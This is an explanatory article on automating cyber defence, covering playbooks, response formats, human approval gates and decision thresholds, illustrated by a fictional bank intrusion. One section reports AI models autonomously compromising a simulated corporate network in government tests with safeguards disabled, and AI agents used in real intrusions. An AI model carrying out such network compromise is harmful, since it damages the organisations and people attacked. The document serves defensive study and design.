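# Automated cyber defence: which responses and warnings machines should trigger, and which decisions people should keep

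## What automated cyber response is and where people fit in it

Automated cyber response is the use of software to act against an attack on a computer network without a person carrying out each step. The action may be as small as blocking traffic from one internet address or as large as switching off a payment system. In automated notification, software sends a warning or report about the attack to another organisation, such as a peer, customer, software maker or authority. Mild forms of automated response are decades old, such as antivirus programs that quarantine suspect files and mail filters that discard suspect messages. The harder cases are actions that interrupt people's work and warnings that lead other organisations to interrupt their own.

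Cyber response starts with an alert, a message from a detection tool that something may be an attack. A false alarm is an alert where there was no attack, or an action that software or a person takes on such an alert. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems, sorts attacks from false alarms, and responds to the attacks.

### One attack, from password to ransomware

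At 18:40 on a Friday, a caller claiming to be from IT support persuades a loan officer at a fictional bank to read out a password and a one-time code and install a "support tool". Calls like this were the second most common way into the networks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025, accounting for 11% of intrusions (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

At 18:44 somebody logs in as the loan officer from a country where the bank has no staff, and a detection tool raises an alert. The centre could block the login's address at the firewall, the device that filters traffic between the bank and the internet. If the loan officer was logging in on holiday, they would lose access for an evening. The block may also fail to keep out an intruder, who probably has other addresses.

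By 18:50 the intruder is controlling the officer's laptop through the support tool. The centre could isolate the laptop, which means cutting all its network connections except the one to the centre's own console. This would stop one person from working.

The laptop's memory still holds the login details of an administrator who repaired it last month. At 19:05 the administrator's account starts searching the staff directory for the first time. The centre could disable the account so that nobody can log in with it, but the same account starts the overnight job that settles card payments. It shouldn't be used for both, but this kind of arrangement is fairly common. Isolating a machine and disabling an account are both forms of containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading without yet removing the attacker.

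At 19:13 the intruder gets onto a file server through a known flaw. The bank has not installed the fix that the software's maker released nine days ago. The centre could install it now, but that would require a restart and might break the loan software.

Over the next hour the intruder copies customer files, deletes the backups and starts the ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that their owner has to pay to read them again. The only option left inside the bank is to shut down the service by taking online banking and payments offline before the encryption reaches the databases. That may save the databases, but it also leaves every customer without a working card on a Friday night.

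Other decisions involve people outside the bank. The centre now has several indicators, technical traces of the attack that others can look for or block, such as an internet address, a domain or a file's fingerprint. It could warn its peers through a sharing centre, a body through which firms in one sector exchange warnings and indicators. It could report to an authority, meaning a regulator, the police or a national cyber agency. If the stolen files went to a hijacked server in a dental practice abroad and the bank's engineers saw how to get in, they could also delete the files. But they would be acting on someone else's machine without knowing what else runs on it and, in most countries, without any legal right to access it.

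### A ladder of actions

Those eight actions form a rough ladder. The higher the rung, the more people an error hurts or the harder it is to undo.

| Action | Whom it hurts if the alert was false | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Whoever uses that address, usually few people | Remove the rule, in seconds |
| Isolate a laptop | One employee | Reconnect it, in minutes |
| Disable an account | One employee, plus any job that runs under the account | Re-enable it and rerun the failed jobs |
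| Install a fix | Everyone who depends on the program | Go back to the old version, in hours, if that is possible |
| Shut down a service | All its customers | Restart it; missed payments stay missed |
| Warn peers | Staff and customers of every firm that acts on the warning | Send a correction, perhaps after the peers have acted |
| Report to an authority | The bank, and others if officials act on the report or pass it on | Amend it; the first version stays on file |
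| Act on a machine someone else owns | Strangers who have never heard of the bank | Often impossible from outside |

This order is a rule of thumb. A mistaken report to an authority might hurt far fewer people than a shutdown, but it ranks high here because nobody can take it back. A response's rank also depends on the case. Blocking one address is usually a minor step, but it becomes a serious one if the address belongs to a cloud service that thousands of businesses share. The same is true of isolating a "laptop" that is actually a hospital workstation in use during an operation.

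Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK government's cyber-defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has published a more detailed framework. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that it judges the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reach and reversibility are roughly the two measures behind the ladder, and criticality covers the case of the hospital workstation. Predictability matters most for fixes because, unlike a blocked address, a new version of a program may not behave the same way every time. An action is low-regret if it is very unlikely to disrupt operations even when the alert behind it is wrong, and most such actions are on the bottom rungs.

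### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the action waits until a person approves it. At 18:50 the bank's software would show an analyst a button to isolate the laptop, and if the analyst was at dinner, the laptop would stay connected. A human is on the loop when the action runs at once and a person watches and can stop or undo it. The software would disconnect the laptop immediately, and the analyst would reconnect it if the loan officer had a good explanation. A human is out of the loop when the software acts and nobody is watching closely enough to intervene.

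These three labels simplify an older and more useful scale of ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines such as aircraft autopilots, set it out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. "In the loop" is roughly level 5 and "on the loop" is roughly level 7. Level 6 falls between them and has no label of its own.

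They also pointed out that a system does four different jobs: it gathers information, analyses it, decides what to do and acts. Each job can have its own level of automation. The bank could let software collect every login record (gathering, near level 10) and rank the alerts by how suspicious they look (analysis, also high), but only suggest a response (decision, level 4). Once an analyst has chosen, the software could disable the account on forty systems within a second (action, high again). Whether the defence is automated is therefore usually too coarse a question. A playbook, a written sequence of response steps and conditions, can set a different level for each step.

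Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the level of automation. The designer first considers how a level would affect people's workload, their grasp of the situation, their tendency to trust the machine too much, and their skills, which they may lose. The designer then considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. Guidance on AI agents, which are language models that choose their own steps and use tools to carry them out, follows the same thinking. In guidance described by digit.fyi, the NCSC tells organisations to settle first how much autonomy an agent needs, since some agents only make suggestions while others get access to live systems and make decisions there.

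### Why speed is the case for automation

The invented intruder took 29 minutes to get from the first login to a second machine, an interval security firms call breakout time. That was the real average for criminal groups in 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026). CrowdStrike found that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the theft of data began within four minutes of entry. CrowdStrike sells automated defences, and these figures come from its own cases. Still, nobody can notice an alert, look up the employee and phone somebody for permission in 27 seconds, though an analyst might do it in 29 minutes on a good evening.

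Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to a second group that does the damage. Kutscher puts the median time from entry to hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. But these hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The first group also now often plants the second group's malware during the break-in, so the 22 seconds measure the delivery of a tool, and the damage comes later. Kutscher is still right to advise treating a routine malware alert as the likely start of something worse and cleaning up before a human attacker takes over, which means acting fast on alerts that a busy centre would leave until morning.

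Mandiant's data also provide the strongest reason not to overemphasize speed. The median intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days. An automatic response cannot start before there is an alert, and containing an intruder half an hour sooner does little for a bank if the intruder has already been inside for two weeks. In 52% of the investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself. In the rest, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outside source, which is a reasonable argument for notification.

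The time available to install a fix is measured in hours. CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that, for flaws with published, working attack code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. A bank that waits nine days to install a fix is late by that standard, but installing every fix untested within the hour carries a different risk.

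AI agents on the attacking side make the least disruptive automated responses less valuable. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an intrusion that CrowdStrike traced at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Defences blocked the agent's first attempt. Twenty-nine seconds later, it had changed tactics and was targeting the domain controller, the server that checks logins across the network. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five scrambled passwords. The attacker behind it compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. The block risked little disruption but delayed the agent by only about half a minute. Cutting off the machine the agent was working from would have been more disruptive, but would probably have slowed it more.

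Some of these attacks take hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a breach investigated by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. AI agents helped an intruder through a company network in under ten hours, work that would once have taken weeks. That is plenty of time for a person to approve an isolation, if someone is on shift. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It considers them fast and cheap but also noisy, and so easy to detect, at least until somebody builds attack tools for stealth. If that is right, there will usually be an alert, but it is uncertain whether anyone will act on it in time.

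### The December 2026 test

The strongest evidence so far of what AI attackers can do alone comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into and take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

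The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than the earlier range and no deliberately planted weak route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

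AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's other limitations. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly like an attacker who already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.

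That last limit matters most for response. The models got past the protections in place, but nobody isolated a machine or disabled an account during the 15 hours they worked, which is a long time to go undisturbed. The test could not measure whether a good team, or good response software, would have removed them. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

The NCSC responded the same day. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argued that the progress of such models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some share of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards, but does not take the result as proof that AI can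 reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expects openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027. It advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, install fixes on the rest within hours, and make sure they can detect suspicious activity on those systems and isolate and recover them. The NCSC also expects such attacks to be detectable for now, but KBY Technologies points out that this helps only if defenders respond in time.

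All of this favours letting software act, but Chismon's September argument weighs against it. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, whereas a defensive action takes place on the live systems it is meant to protect, and a bad fix or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender feared. It is also harder for software to tell whether a defence has worked than whether a break-in has. Chismon wrote that, to some board members, an outage caused by the company's own defenders would look much like one caused by an attacker, except that they could ring the defenders and shout at them.

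If the bank waits half an hour to isolate the laptop, it could lose the file server, while isolating the laptop by mistake would disrupt a loan officer's evening. With the payment system, waiting could lose the bank its databases, but acting by mistake would cut off all its customers. At each rung of the ladder, the defender has to weigh what it could lose by waiting for a person against what everyone would lose if the software acts and is wrong.

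## How an alert becomes a defensive action and a warning to other firms

At 18:50 on the Friday of the attack on the fictional bank, the intruder uses the fake support tool to take over the loan officer's laptop. The tool contacts a server that the intruder controls to get its instructions. Suppose the server's address is 203.0.113.57, from a range that internet standards reserve for examples. Blocking that address is the lowest rung of the ladder, but it still takes several steps. For most of these steps, the bank can let software decide or bring in a person.

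Orchestration software, sold under the abbreviation SOAR, links the steps. It runs playbooks by sending commands to firewalls, account systems and other security tools. The bank's tools usually come from several makers, and its peers have bought different ones, so the tools need common formats. OASIS, an international standards body, publishes STIX for describing a threat, TAXII for transporting the description, CACAO for playbooks and OpenC2 for commands.

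### Checking the address

A detection tool on the laptop finds that a program new to the bank is contacting an unfamiliar address every 30 seconds. It raises an alert, which the orchestration software receives.

The software first checks the address against two lists. The block list holds addresses the bank already refuses. If 203.0.113.57 is on it, something is wrong with the firewall, because the traffic got out. The allow list holds addresses the bank must not cut off by accident, such as those of its card processor and cloud provider. If the address is on the allow list, the software should pass the decision to an analyst rather than close the alert, because intruders also rent space from big cloud providers.

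The next step is enrichment, in which the software gathers facts about the address. It checks reputation services for reports about the address, looks up its owner, and searches a month of the bank's own traffic records for other machines that have contacted it. The traffic search is probably the most useful of these checks and the easiest to misread. If only one laptop has used the address, for six minutes, a block would hurt almost nobody. An address that 400 machines have used every day for two years probably belongs to a supplier, and blocking it would then cause an outage, but it's also possible that all 400 machines are infected. A high count means that both a mistaken block and a delay could do more harm, so a sensible rule sends that case to a person.

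Much of the reputation data arrives in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). OASIS approved version 2.1, which builds on specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, in June 2021. A STIX indicator is a short record that software can read, containing a pattern to look for, here traffic to 203.0.113.57, and a date from which the pattern is valid. It can also include an end date, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and the identity of its creator.

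The end date is optional, which is a problem for internet addresses. Elastic's *Custom Threat Intelligence*, a page of product documentation, shows a sample indicator with a start date in 2015 and no end date. This does little harm because the sample describes a file's fingerprint, which will keep matching the same file. But an internet address can pass to a new user within days, and acting on an old warning then blocks somebody innocent.

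### The playbook

The bank's decision rule is part of a playbook. A short one might look like this, with invented thresholds:

```
PLAYBOOK: a laptop contacts a suspicious address
Possible disruption: 20 out of 100     Valid until: 31 March 2027

1. Check the address against the allow list and the block list.
2. Look up its reputation, its owner, and which of our machines
   have contacted it in the past 30 days.
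3. IF   it is not on the allow list
   AND  reputation confidence is at least 80
   AND  fewer than 5 of our machines have contacted it
        -> go to step 4
   OTHERWISE
        -> go to step 5

4. AUTOMATIC: block the address at the outer firewalls
   for 24 hours, then go to step 6.

5. WAIT FOR APPROVAL: ask the analyst on duty whether to block.
        Yes                      -> go to step 4
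        No                       -> record the reason and stop
        No answer in 10 minutes  -> phone the duty manager;
                                    leave the address open

6. Open a ticket with the evidence, the firewall's rule number
   and the time the block ends.
7. Draft a notice for the sharing centre. An analyst checks it
   before it goes out.
```

CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for writing such a playbook so that different products can read it. In OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (November 2023), step 3 would be an "if-condition", step 4 an action with a command for a machine, and step 5 an action with a "manual" command. *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation* (Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that runs CACAO playbooks and pauses at each manual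 command to ask the user to confirm.

The last line of step 5 determines whether the software needs a person's approval to block the address. A CACAO step can have a timeout, after which the software treats the step as failed and goes to whatever step the playbook's author chose for that case. The bank's author chose to leave the address open if nobody answers, as might happen on a Friday evening with nobody at the desk. If the timeout led to step 4 instead, the software would block the address unless the analyst vetoed it within ten minutes. That one-line edit would move the playbook from level 5 to level 6 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale. For steps with no timeout, OASIS advises product developers to consider imposing one, so that an unanswered question can't hold up a playbook indefinitely.

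The disruption score at the top, which CACAO calls "impact", is the author's estimate from 0 to 100 of how much the playbook itself might affect the organisation, not how serious the attack is. OASIS suggests a score of 1 for a playbook that only investigates, and more for one that changes firewalls or quarantines laptops. A bank could require approval for every playbook scoring above, say, 40. But the score is subjective, and an author outside the bank can't know, for example, that one of the bank's administrator accounts also starts the card settlement job.

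### The command and how to undo it

At step 4 the software has to tell the firewalls what to do. OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a common language for this. A command needs an action from a fixed list of 20, such as "deny", "contain" or "restore", and a target. On the model of the samples in OASIS's *OpenC2 Actuator Profile for Packet Filtering Version 1.0* (2024), a draft that covers firewalls, the bank's command would look roughly like this:

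```
{
  "action": "deny",
  "target": { "ipv4_connection": {
      "protocol": "tcp", "dst_addr": "203.0.113.57" } },
  "args": { "duration": 86400000,
      "pf": { "direction": "egress" } },
  "actuator": { "pf": { "named_group": "perimeter" } }
}
```

In words, the firewalls in the group "perimeter" should refuse outgoing traffic to 203.0.113.57 for 86,400,000 milliseconds, which is 24 hours. (TCP is the protocol that carries most web and mail traffic.)

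A blank field in the target means "any", so this command covers every port and every machine behind those firewalls, as the bank intends. But if a bug dropped the address and left only the protocol, the firewalls would receive a valid order to block most of the bank's outgoing traffic. Leaving out the firewall group would also widen the command, because every firewall able to carry it out should then do so.

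In the 2024 draft of OASIS's OpenC2 language, a command such as a block starts at once and never expires if the sender gives neither an end time nor a duration. The end date on a STIX indicator doesn't carry over to the command automatically, so the orchestration software has to convert it into a duration for the firewall.

OASIS designed the OpenC2 command language for use after a person or program has detected the event, decided to act and established that the action is warranted. OpenC2 does not itself assess whether the block is a good idea. It does include a reply for a device that understands a command but refuses to carry it out, so the firewall's owner can add limits there. Any other check on the decision has to come earlier, in the playbook.

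The firewall confirms the block and returns a rule number, such as 4471. To undo the block, the analyst sends a command to delete that rule. This is cleaner than adding an "allow" rule to cancel the "deny", which would leave two contradictory rules that could confuse someone later. Step 6 puts the number in the ticket so that an analyst can find it quickly if a supplier calls during the night because they can't connect.

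Sometimes an action only partly works. If two of three outer firewalls accept the command and the third doesn't respond, the intruder may still have a way out. CACAO leaves the definition of a successful step to each product, and OASIS advises implementers to consider adding rollback steps in case one of several simultaneous steps fails. For a firewall block, the bank would probably prefer to keep the two blocks that worked and call someone about the third firewall.

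### What goes into a notice

The bank now has information its peers could use. A good notice includes enough detail for them to decide whether to act and how.

| Part | In the bank's notice | What the recipient does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Outgoing traffic to 203.0.113.57 | Searches for it or blocks it |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100; seen on one laptop, confirmed by an analyst | Compares it with the firm's own threshold for blocking |
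| Time | First seen Friday 18:50, last seen 18:56 | Decides how far back to search |
| Suggested action | Block for 72 hours, and isolate any machine that has contacted the address | Finds machines that the intruder already controls, which a block alone would miss |
| Expiry | Monday 18:50 | Removes the block |
| Contact | The sharing centre's duty desk, with a case number | Asks questions or reports a mistake |

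STIX can hold all of this, but the "course of action" record in version 2.1 describes the suggested action only in prose, which software can't execute. A firm that wants to send executable steps needs to attach a playbook. Nitz, Zadnik and colleagues worked with the CACAO committee on a way to attach playbooks in MISP, a popular platform for sharing threat data.

OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before a recipient can run them, because every network is different. Nitz and colleagues point out that a playbook full of details about the sender's network is useless to a firm with different systems, and risky to send to anyone the sender doesn't fully trust. They note that removing those details makes the playbook safe to share but too general to run, so somebody at the receiving firm has to fill the gaps by hand.

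The bank also has to remove anything that identifies people or the bank itself. The loan officer's name can appear in the laptop's network name, in a file path, or in the "To" line of an email that an analyst pasted in as evidence. The titles of stolen files may contain customers' names. Internal addresses can identify the bank, as can the fingerprint of a document that only it has, or the creator field of the STIX record. If the bank wants to stay anonymous, the sharing centre can publish the indicator under its own identity, which is why the contact in the table is the centre's desk. But if the bank removes too much, leaving only an address with no time or evidence, recipients cannot check it.

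Software can strip out known names and internal addresses, but it may not recognise a document title that identifies the victim. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues interviewed ten experts at five organisations, then designed a system in which a person reviews each playbook for private and confidential material before release. They handled official reports similarly. In a demonstration based on a Slovenian electricity distributor, their software could fill in the national incident report automatically, but published it only after confirmation. This division of work seems reasonable, because a person is slow to fill in a form but can check one in a few minutes.

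### Who may see it

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. TLP:RED information is for the named recipients only. Under TLP:AMBER, recipients may share information within their own organisation and with its clients on a need-to-know basis, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community but not publicly, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. STIX records and CACAO playbooks can carry these labels in machine-readable form.

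The labels depend on cooperation, because a server can withhold a TLP:AMBER notice from outsiders but can't stop a member from forwarding it. Automation also makes accidental leaks easier. If a recipient's enrichment step submits every new file to a public scanning website, it may publish a TLP:AMBER file within seconds of receiving it. The bank's playbook therefore needs to check the label both before it queries an outside service and before it sends a notice. A CACAO playbook can carry more than one marking, and OASIS sets no rule for which one takes precedence if they conflict. The cautious choice is to apply the stricter one and ask the sender.

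The bank would probably choose TLP:GREEN for 203.0.113.57. A stricter label would keep the intruder from learning that the bank has found the server, but fewer firms would get the warning.

### From the sharing centre to the other firms

The bank sends the notice through TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), the sharing centre runs a server with one or more "collections" of threat records. It can keep separate groups of collections for different sets of members. The bank posts its STIX record to a collection and can check whether the server accepted it. Other firms' software then requests everything added since it last checked.

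Members therefore fetch warnings from the server, which does not push them out. OASIS planned a second service, "channels", that would send new records to subscribers at once, but version 2.1 only reserves the name. A firm that checks once an hour will wait half an hour on average for the bank's warning, about as long as the average criminal intruder took in 2025 to get from the first machine to a second. Checking every minute takes few resources and removes nearly all of this delay. If a new member's software doesn't give a starting date, the server sends the oldest records first, and the software may work through months of stale addresses before it reaches tonight's.

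The centre usually processes threat data before publishing it. IACD's *Shareable Automation and Orchestration Workflows* (2020), a report by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on a pilot with US state and local governments, sets out seven steps. The software polls its sources, extracts possible indicators, determines which ones need a score, estimates how much members would regret acting on each, assigns the scores, writes the STIX message and posts it to the TAXII server. The laboratory added scoring because ordinary threat feeds often had poor data and didn't let defenders quickly tell what mattered or what to do about it. The regret estimate is the basis of the low-regret method, which the laboratory and its partners later tried in live networks.

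Each firm that receives the bank's notice should treat it like any other new alert by checking its own allow list, searching its own traffic and applying its own threshold. This is slower than automatically blocking everything the centre sends, but it helps stop one firm's mistake from spreading to the others. If the bank wrongly reported an address that belongs to a payroll service, and 300 members blocked it automatically, all 300 would have trouble paying their staff. Checking their own allow lists first would prevent the block at some of those firms.

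Repetition can also make a weak report look strong. If ten members pass on the bank's indicator under their own names, the eleventh sees ten reports and its reputation score for the address rises, even though only one laptop at one bank contacted that address. Keeping the original creator's identity on the record helps recipients spot this, which is an argument against anonymity. The sharing centre can partly solve the problem by using one consistent case number.

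If the bank finds out that the indicator was wrong, it can mark it as revoked. Members' software will pick up the change the next time it checks for updates, but will remove the block only if the member has set it to do so. Otherwise, the block will end on the notice's expiry date, but only at firms that copied that date into their firewall rules.

### Replacing the playbook with an AI agent

A fixed playbook handles only the address. An AI agent given the same alert could read the login records and see that the loan officer had logged in from abroad six minutes earlier. It could then check the helpdesk's records, find no ticket for a support call, and hypothesise that a caller had tricked the officer. To test this, it might search the phone system for other calls from the same number and find that two more employees had received one. It would then pick tools for the response, perhaps isolating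 the laptop and asking for approval to reset those two employees' passwords. It would also write the notice and include the phone call, which an address lookup would not have found.

Agents are attractive mainly because nobody has to foresee the sequence of steps they take. Intruders change their methods, and playbook authors can't write a branch for everything. An agent can also carry on when something ordinary breaks, such as a reputation service that doesn't respond, whereas a playbook might fail.

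The drawback of an agent is that the bank can no longer read in advance what the software will do. Step 3 of the playbook has three yes-or-no conditions, so a tester can try all eight combinations in an afternoon. The playbook may still be wrong, but it will be wrong in the same way every time, so the bank can find and fix the error. An agent may respond differently to the same alert on two occasions, and its behaviour may change when the supplier updates the model.

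Testing an agent therefore lets the bank estimate the agent's error rate but can't guarantee that it will avoid harmful actions. Suppose the bank replays 300 old alerts and the agent never takes a harmful action. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 1% here. If the bank gets 1,000 alerts a week, the test result is still consistent with about ten harmful actions a week. The estimate also assumes that future alerts will resemble the old ones, but the agent is meant to handle alerts that don't.

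Such an agent also reads text that outsiders can influence, which is a reason to limit its permissions.

A cautious design lets the agent freely read records, propose explanations and draft notices, but lets it change the network only by starting a playbook that people have already tested. The bank loses some of the flexibility it was paying for, but it knows that the worst the agent can do is run the wrong playbook on the wrong machine.

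Marking a step as manual in a CACAO playbook does not guarantee that a person decides, because OASIS defines a manual command as one for a human or for a system that acts on a human's behalf. A bank could let an agent answer the approval question in step 5, and the playbook would still list the step as manual. If the bank wants a person to decide, it has to enforce that in the approval system, for example by requiring the analyst to log in and confirm.

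### Where to put a human check

An approval gate such as step 5 is the most direct check, and the only common one that requires a person to approve each action. It works if somebody is there, has the evidence on screen and has time to read it. If a bank puts a gate on every action, requests will soon pile up and an analyst will click "yes" to clear the queue, so gates are best kept for actions that are rare or disruptive.

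A limit on actions per hour lets the software handle ordinary cases alone and brings in a person when something unusual happens. The bank might allow five automatic isolations an hour. A faulty detection rule that flags every laptop would then cut off five employees for the evening, and the sixth isolation would wait for an analyst. In a real ransomware outbreak, though, the same limit would delay the isolation of hundreds of machines, so reaching it must trigger a phone call. Limiting the number of machines, accounts or addresses affected is safer than limiting the number of requests. OpenC2 lets a device report the maximum number of requests it accepts per minute, but a single request can block a range of 16.7 million addresses.

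A protected-asset list names the systems that software may not act on without approval. Nitz and colleagues built a prototype around such a list and connected it to a working security operations centre. When an ordinary computer seemed to be communicating with malware, the software blocked the traffic automatically. When the computer was on the organisation's list of critical assets, an analyst examined the alert. They report that this resolved most alerts quickly with little risk of disruption but took considerable effort to set up, though they give no figures for either. The method depends on the list being right. The administrator's account that starts the bank's card settlement job should be on it, but will be only if somebody remembered that the job runs from that account. Waiting for an analyst also makes the response slowest on the systems an intruder most wants.

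Staged rollout suits fixes and new detection rules. The bank installs a fix on 1% of its machines, waits an hour, and continues only if those machines still work. It can introduce a playbook similarly, with a trial that only records the actions the playbook would have taken. After a few weeks, an analyst can compare the record with what people decided. Staging suits containment poorly, because an intruder on 50 machines could keep using the other 49 while the bank isolates the first and watches for side effects.

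Automatic expiry prevents a forgotten block from staying in place indefinitely. If nobody reviews the block on 203.0.113.57, it ends after 24 hours, and whoever rents the address next can reach the bank's customers and staff. However, an intruder could wait for the block to expire and then return. The software can reduce this risk by asking an analyst an hour before the deadline whether to extend the block, and by extending it automatically if machines inside the bank are still trying to reach the address.

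A stop switch halts all automated actions at once. It should work even when the orchestration software has failed or cut off the network, so it can't depend on the same servers and logins. The bank needs to decide beforehand what the switch does to actions already under way. If the software has isolated 200 laptops in the past minute, stopping new isolations won't reconnect them, and reconnecting them all could let a real intruder back in. It is safer to have one control that stops new actions and another that uses the rule numbers and other details in the tickets to reverse old ones. Both need strong protection, since an intruder who gets hold of the stop switch can turn off the bank's automated defences.

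## Theory: when a machine should act without asking

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to compare the harm of waiting for a person with the harm of a mistaken action. All figures in the examples from the fictional bank are invented.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the chance that an alert is true, L the harm that acting now prevents if it is true, and C the harm that acting does if it is a false alarm. Doing nothing counts as zero. Acting gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pL − (1 − p)C. That is more than zero when

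p > C / (C + L)

Suppose nobody at the bank uses the address 203.0.113.57. A mistaken block costs $50, mostly for the time spent removing it later, and a correct one prevents $20,000 of damage. The threshold is 50 / 20,050, or about 0.25%, so blocking is worthwhile even if only one such alert in 300 is true.

Shutting down the payment system costs the bank $2 million, whether or not the attack is real, because it cuts off customers. If the attack is real, the shutdown also prevents $7 million of ransomware damage, for a net saving of $5 million. The threshold for a shutdown is therefore a 2 / (2 + 5) probability that the attack is real, or about 29%.

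The rule is older than automated cyber response. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives it for LookOut, a Microsoft program that guessed from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting.

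Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, applied similar reasoning to network attacks. They scored each type of attack for damage and for the cost of responding, and multiplied both scores by the importance of the target, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. A remote break-in that gained full control of a machine scored 100 for damage and 60 for response, so it was worth acting on. Simple probing scored 2 and 5, so the software should only log it. They also scored false alarms. If the software cuts off a legitimate user, the penalty can be as high as the damage from an attack that makes the same machine unavailable, which is reasonable because the user loses access either way.

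Lee and colleagues used relative scores because earlier work on risk had found that converting everything into dollars tends to mislead. The bank's figures have the same weakness, but errors in them matter more for some actions than for others. If a mistaken block actually cost $500, the threshold would still be only 2.4%. If a mistaken shutdown cost $5 million instead of $2 million, and a correct one still saved $5 million net, the threshold would rise from 29% to 50%.

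L is also hard to know in advance, because a response may fail to stop the intruder and so prevent nothing. Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) therefore proposed software that picks the response with the greatest expected benefit and adjusts its choices based on which earlier responses worked.

### When asking a person pays

Now suppose the software can ask an analyst first. The analyst catches a share h of false alarms, the wait costs D if the attack is real, and the review itself costs k. Compared with acting at once, asking saves hC on a false alarm and loses D on a true one, so it pays when

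(1 − p)hC > pD + k

Suppose an alert on the payment system is 60% likely to be true. The analyst catches 80% of false alarms, a ten-minute wait costs $300,000 if the attack is real, and the review costs $200. Asking the analyst saves an expected 0.4 × 0.8 × $2 million = $640,000 by catching false alarms, and costs an expected 0.6 × $300,000 + $200 = $180,200. The software should therefore ask, even though 60% is well above the 29% at which acting becomes better than doing nothing.

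For the address, suppose the alert is 5% likely to be true, the analyst catches 90% of false alarms, waiting costs $4,000 if the alert is true, and the review costs $20. The expected saving from asking (the left side) is about $43 and the expected cost (the right side) is $220, so the software should block without asking. Even an analyst who caught every false alarm could save no more than $50, the cost of wrongly blocking the address.

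Putting the two formulas together gives three ranges for each action:

| Action | Do nothing if p is | Ask if p is | Act at once if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the unused address | below 0.16% | 0.16% to 0.62% | above 0.62% |
| Shut down payments | below 8% | 8% to 84% | above 84% |

In Pauker and Kassirer's model, a doctor can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat. LookOut could likewise wait, ask the user, or open the calendar.

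The approval formula overrates the analyst by assuming that they never reject a true alert. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a comparison that includes the misses and false alarms of both the person and the machine. In the payment example, asking is no longer worthwhile once the analyst wrongly rejects more than about one in six real attacks.

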